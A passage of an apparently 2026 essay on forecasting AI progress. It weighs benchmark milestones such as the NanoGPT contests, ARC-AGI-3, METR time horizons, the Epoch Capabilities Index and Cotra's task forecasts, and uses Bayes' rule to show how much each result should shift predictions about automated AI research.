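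Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) allows more data but emphasizes computing power. Entrants get 100 million tokens of text and try to predict unseen text as accurately as possible. One track has almost no limit on computing time. People improved the records rapidly in the spring, but none up to 4 May credits an AI agent. Some contributors may have used coding agents without saying so.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, report one of the strongest results under Slowrun's rules. Their program saves many versions of a model during training, trains each new version partly to imitate the previous one, and combines the versions' predictions. This made training about 12.9 times as data-efficient as an ordinary baseline. An existing approach, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, had already reached about ten times. The best result took 960 passes through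 the text, so the gain in data efficiency required a great deal of computation. The work also shows that people were still making progress on the problem without an automated researcher.

A third contest uses the NanoGPT speedrun's small model but counts training steps instead of time. In the version described in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), entrants can't change how much text the model reads at each step, so training in fewer steps means learning from less text. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the count to 2,930 in May, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. Two agents had run about 10,000 experiments in two weeks.

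People then improved on that, and by the time of a larger trial with 18 models, someone had claimed a record of 2,600 steps. According to a summary of Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the best agent result was 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5, which started from a program that needed 3,290. If each step used the same amount of text, the agent's program used 17% less text than the starting program, and the claimed human record would use 21% less. The leading agents generally relied on techniques that people had already published.

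The contests therefore support a modest version of both claims. Agents can find ways for small models to learn from less text, and can sometimes compete with people at it. But these savings are tiny compared with AlphaStar's 2,500-fold gap, and nobody has shown that they carry over to the largest models. The agents may also succeed without being fast learners themselves, since they can draw on what people have written about training language models.

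### Whether views changed during 2026

Patel maintained his main point in *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), where he wrote that it was unclear whether training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thought models had improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. This view is compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 results, because better training data could make a model learn faster in context without making its training more efficient.

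By August, Patel was writing about what would happen once models could keep learning after release. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) argues that safety rules would need rethinking because they assume training ends before people start using a model. He had already said in December that such learning would transform everything, so this apparent change of emphasis doesn't show that he now expects it sooner.

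The disagreement within the industry predates the 2026 results. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel in 2025 that models' inability to keep learning was a serious obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Amodei's side can now point to models' performance on unfamiliar games, and Patel's to the lack of clear improvement over repeated play.

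### Four combinations of learning and research

If AI learned games slowly and did little to automate research, the sceptics would be broadly right. Companies would have to keep buying data for each new skill, and progress would depend on how much they could collect. Human-level AI would probably take decades unless people found a better way to train it.

If AI learned quickly but contributed little to research, it could become useful in many jobs without making AI progress much faster. Offices could show an agent their procedures and expect it to improve with practice, while AI labs might still have to wait for computing power or for people with good ideas. This combination would be easy to miss on research benchmarks, even though it could have large economic effects.

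If AI learns slowly but is good at automating research, it would improve rapidly at tasks with plenty of data or automatic scoring but struggle with a particular firm's unwritten habits. Forethought expects something like this at first, then a discovery that lets AI learn as efficiently as people. It expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within about a year of that discovery. Patel doubts that slow-learning AI would make the discovery.

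If AI both learned quickly and automated research, the two abilities would reinforce each other. Agents would learn from their own failed experiments, and their research would produce still better learners. Neither Patel's argument nor the AlphaStar objection would then give much reason to expect a delay, although limited computing power could still cause one.

In the spring, the evidence best fit slow learning with partial research automation. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code in May, when the best official ARC-AGI-3 scores were still below 1%. Even allowing for the harness's effect on those scores, AI could evidently take over much of a laboratory's programming before it could learn unfamiliar games well.

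By December, leading models learned short games quickly, which made the evidence for a combination of fast learning and strong automation stronger but still incomplete. Nobody had shown comparable improvement over months of work, and the latest public figures from laboratories suggested that AI had not yet doubled their overall pace. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could run hundreds of tests but drew poor conclusions from them, which suggests that the research tasks not yet automated may depend more on learning than programming did.

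A forecaster predicting how fast AI companies will improve their models over the next year or two should therefore give more attention to research milestones. Game milestones matter more for predicting when AI will learn ordinary jobs, provided that testers measure improvement over many hours. For the harder parts of research, the most useful tests would be contests like the step-count speedrun, with an added record of whether an agent's hundredth experiment is better chosen than its tenth.

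## How much a milestone should change a forecast

Forecasters who agree on which milestones to watch can still disagree about how far a result should move them. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the calculation:

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before it} \times \frac{P(\text{result if the claim is true})}{P(\text{result if the claim is false})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a forecast of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

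Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will take over most AI research by the end of 2028, and an agent then passes the official score on PostTrainBench. (The numbers here are invented.) The forecaster thinks an agent had a 90% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the forecast to 27%. If an agent had only a 10% chance of passing when the claim is false, the ratio would be 9, the odds would rise to 2.25, and the forecast would be 69%.

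The same rule applies when the result doesn't come:

| Chance of the result if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Forecast if the result comes | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

When everyone expects a milestone, its absence can therefore lower a forecast more than its arrival would raise it. In the first row, the milestone has a 66% chance of arriving, and the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 20%. A forecaster who expects a milestone to raise the forecast on average should already have a higher forecast.

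### Results that come together

A second, independent result with the same probabilities (90% and 60%) multiplies the odds by 1.5 again and raises the forecast from 27% to 36%. But suppose the second result is the same agent passing the official score on a fifth small model. After passing on four, it will probably pass on the fifth whether or not the larger claim is true. If the probabilities are now 98% and 95%, the odds are multiplied by only 1.03, and the forecast rises to about 28%.

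This matters in AI because one new model can set records on many benchmarks in the same week. Ten independent results, each with a ratio of 1.5, would take a forecast from 20% to 94%, but benchmark results usually aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on tests of mathematics and computer use tend to rise along with scores on tests of coding and machine-learning engineering, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. A forecaster who has already accounted for a model's good coding scores should therefore expect good scores on the other tests, and change the forecast only if they differ from that expectation.

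### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can base their expectations on trends, but most benchmarks can't show a long one because models soon reach the maximum score and researchers replace the test with a harder one on a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by combining tasks of very different difficulty and rating each by how long it takes a human expert, from a second to many hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

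A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Someone deciding what to delegate without checking the work would care more about the shorter figure.

One of Cotra's main forecasts in January 2026 was that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure because recent progress might have been faster. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100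 hours.

The 12-hour figure alone would not justify such a large change. The old trend implied about six hours by February, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been on trend. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra relied more on results from individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though they worked from very precise specifications.

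METR could add longer tasks, but Cotra doubts the measure would keep its meaning. You can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but you can split most year-long software projects into pieces that take a few weeks. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to do much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without much improvement in the underlying ability. She doesn't expect this to work fully, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. A colleague of hers suggested rating a task by how long a large team would need, so that the measured horizon would rise more slowly.

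### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In January 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index combined results from 37 benchmarks into one score for each model. Its units have no meaning of their own, but a forecaster can convert a value into an expected score on a particular test. According to Planned Obsolescence, an index of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the main part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

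The best model in January scored 154, and the index had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Cotra extended that trend to forecast a score of 169 for the end of 2026. For any benchmark in the index that was far from its maximum, she predicted the score the trend implied. Forecasting this way is useful for anyone watching milestones because it gives them a number to compare the result with.

How surprising a result looks also depends on whether it is compared with an older trend line or a newer one. Epoch AI found strong evidence that the index and METR's horizon have both risen faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast, but several other curves fitted almost as well.

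### ARC-AGI-3 against the trend

On the Standard harness, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. There was no comparable jump in the index. Even on OpenAI's own version of the index, the company's models improved only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend.

Both can happen when general ability improves steadily, because benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while a test is too hard, rise quickly once models can do part of it, and level off near the top. Take a curve on which the ratio of points won to points missed triples every month:

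| Months after March | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% | 55% | 79% |

The record was 30.2% after four months and 62.7% after a little over five, very close to this curve. The curve is a crude fit made after the fact. The real scores hardly moved before the summer, and the curve would have reached about 98% by early December, when the best reported score was 81.2%. Still, it shows that a jump of this size can happen without a sudden change in the rate of progress. The scoring rule also makes the rise steeper.

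Nobody could have drawn this curve in March, because when every model scores below 1%, the scores don't show how much better a model has to be before it starts to succeed. A sensible forecaster would have thought a jump in 2026 quite possible even at the usual rate of progress, so the jump was weak evidence that AI progress in general had sped up.

The milestone was better evidence for the learning claim. One benchmark among dozens hardly moves the index, so models could become much better at working out unfamiliar games while the index kept to its existing trend. The evidence for the learning claim is the amount by which a model's score exceeds the score predicted from its index value. If two models have the same index value and one does far better at the games, either it has gained an ability that the index doesn't measure or its developer trained it on similar games.

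### Cotra's ten forecasts

Cotra's ten task forecasts for 2026 cover five fields, with an easier task and a harder one in each. In August she scored them early in Planned Obsolescence, with a lot of help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player | Not met |
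| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A short film of festival standard | Not met |
| Designing games | A simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably met | A ten-hour game as good as one of her favourites | Not met |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

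She judged mathematics well ahead of her predictions, playing and designing games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

A simple count gives a slightly lower figure. Cotra expected about five of the ten tasks to be met by the end of the year, and 60% of the time had passed, so an even pace would have produced three. Three had been met or probably met, or four with the mathematics paper, so progress was 0% to 33% faster than an even pace. The range is this wide because there are so few tasks that counting one doubtful case changes the result substantially. But Cotra may have expected more of the tasks to be met late in the year, as AI improved, in which case an even pace is the wrong comparison.

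The ten results also overlap. An AI that can make a festival-quality film can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute video, and Cotra later thought she had set those two tasks too close together. So the ten results probably amount to about five independent pieces of evidence, one per field.

### Why she did not simply raise her forecast

Cotra had given near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance for 2026. She defined it as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. At the time, she thought that firing the staff would basically stop progress. Some other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high, but by March it felt about right to her again. She still considered full automation much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because AI systems were worse than people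 at research judgement and creativity.

In August she wrote that the faster milestones should not automatically raise her probability of such extreme outcomes. One reason was that she had tended to choose tasks that are easy to specify, which suit AI better. Several people whose views she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI's progress.

The differences between fields support her caution. Mathematics moved fastest, and a program can check whether a formal proof is right. Planning a wedding takes months of dealing with caterers and guests, and no program can check whether the wedding went well. If she had chosen four logistics tasks and one in mathematics, the overall result might have been on schedule. Running a research laboratory takes both kinds of work, so the average over five fields is a poor guide to when AI will be able to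 do it.

The definition of automation matters too. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. She separates three thresholds:

- Adequacy is the point when AI could make some progress by itself if all the people left.
- Parity is when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
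- Supremacy is when progress would speed up if the people left.

She thought AI research was close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years after that. The Decoder also reports Clark's 60% forecast that an AI will train its own successor by the end of 2028, which is a different event.

A fairly easy way to look for parity is to ask researchers whether they would give up their whole team to keep their AI agents. OpenAI's researchers answered nearly this question when they said they would give up 40% of their team to keep their best agents for three months. Their answers cover only three months, but they suggest that OpenAI was still some way from parity in October.

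### How well forecasters have done

A forecaster also needs to know how reliable such expectations are, and AI Digest's survey for 2025 is a good test. At the turn of that year, 421 people predicted scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the best results by the end of the year:

| Benchmark | When the survey opened | After OpenAI announced o3 | Median forecast | Result |
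|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than AI's earlier score of 2% suggests, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, soon after the survey opened. AI Futures Project's counts imply that about two-thirds of the forecasters answered after that announcement, so most only had to predict the rise from 24%. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction raised that result by six points.

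The median forecast was therefore close on two benchmarks and off by 7 to 20 points on the other three. A score five points higher than expected is well within ordinary forecasting error, so it shouldn't change anyone's forecast much.

Forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by December 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and the high end of the growth rates that many forecasters used, the prediction would still have been about $19 billion. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and other weapons to "high", which it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology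 as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was only about 0.6%.

These forecasters expected human-level AI sooner than most people do, yet they underestimated AI's revenue by almost half. Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but also underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion. For 2026, AI Digest and AI Futures Project again asked about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and added questions about uplift.

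### Time horizon, uplift and revenue as anchors

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. These measures are broader than any one milestone, but each has become harder to interpret.

AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizon to predict when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, which amounts to parity in programming alone. The group defines it as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its first update of 2026, the group moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR had published revised measurements, so part of the change came from better measurement rather than from anything new that AI had done.

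Coding uplift would be more direct evidence for the research claim. The best way to measure it is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they take. But METR (2026) reported in February that its latest experiment had become unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed the people who would have shown the biggest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. And it couldn't accurately measure time for developers who ran several agents at once. METR still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

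Unlike a benchmark score, revenue can't be raised by training a model on the answers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Total growth can accelerate like this even when each company grows at a constant rate. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the total grows faster. For example, if two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows fourfold every year and the other tenfold, their combined revenue grows 7 times in the first year and 8.3 times in the second.

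Revenue is also weak evidence about either claim. A company could earn far more by selling the same coding agent to more customers, even if the agent learned slowly and contributed nothing to research.

### A surprise in the trend

By November, METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its report. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

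Much of the evidence for this came from models that Anthropic had not released, so released models alone didn't show it clearly. The "usual rate" of the public index in 2026 therefore depended partly on which models Epoch AI could test.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If so, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust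 METR's judgement more than they should need to.

Some of the remaining evidence adds very little. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that in informal polls, staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The respondents also work on the models and know the models' scores, so the polls are not independent of the index.

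The report changed several forecasts by years. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had estimated about a 4% chance of an acceleration like the one METR found.

An unlikely result justifies a large update only if it was much more likely on one view than on another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a fast view of AI progress and 90% to a slow view. Such an acceleration has a 25% chance on the fast view and a 1.7% chance on the slow view, so its overall chance is about 4%. Seeing it would raise the probability of the fast view from 10% to 62%. If it had a 4% chance on both views, seeing it would change neither view's probability. The size of the update also depends on the chance that the measurement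 is wrong, because an index that exaggerates progress could show an acceleration on either view.

Thezvi argues that many people were correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that AI was speeding up their work, so anyone who believed them should have expected roughly what METR found. For those people, the report added little new evidence, like the fifth small model in the example above. Forecasters who had discounted the companies' statements as marketing had reason to change their forecasts much more, since METR accepts no payment from the companies.

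Smaller updates are easier to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit under 30%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. This implies that AI's success on very large programming tasks was more than twice as likely if full automation is coming by then than if it is not. That seems reasonable, though it is less obvious for tasks chosen because a program can check the answer.

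### Mistakes in using milestones

Many milestones are proxies, tasks that stand in for something harder to measure. Programs mastered chess by searching through moves, though people had once taken good chess as a sign of general reasoning. RE-Bench has a similar weakness. Epoch AI notes that the RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many jobs running at once. Naam finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could reliably do in real work grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's trend implied.

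The best protection is to pair every proxy with a direct measurement, even a rough one. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on that work was probably no more than about four hours. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The tasks and models differ, but a forecaster interested in research should start from the lower figure. It also helps to write down, before the next result arrives, how a system could succeed without the ability in question, because this determines how likely the result is if the system lacks that ability.

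Easily specified tasks bias a forecast even when nobody uses them as proxies. To reduce this bias, a forecaster could list everything a research team did last month, draw ten items at random, and ask experienced researchers to judge whether an agent could do each one. Their judgments would be less consistent than the results of an automatic test, but the sample would include hard-to-specify tasks such as deciding which experiment to drop.

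Vague wording lets people read the same result differently. Cotra at first counted her mathematics forecast as clearly beaten because agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. Readers objected that she had specified a publishable paper, and that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write one. She could have avoided this dispute by deciding in January how to score a correct proof with a bad explanation. Forecasters can usually find such problems by working through a few borderline cases in advance, and a named judge can settle the rest, as in the Metaculus question on general AI.

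Forecasters also change the standard after seeing the result, sometimes for good reasons. Cotra says openly that she now prefers parity to her original 25% threshold for automated research. An outside body can also change the standard. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

A forecaster can deal with this by recording the milestone's exact wording and the planned update for each outcome, then scoring the result by that wording even if a better test has appeared. The better test should get its own forecast. Erdil's 2023 statement about the shooter game covered only one outcome, because he didn't say how far he would change his forecast in the other direction if 2025 ended without such an AI.
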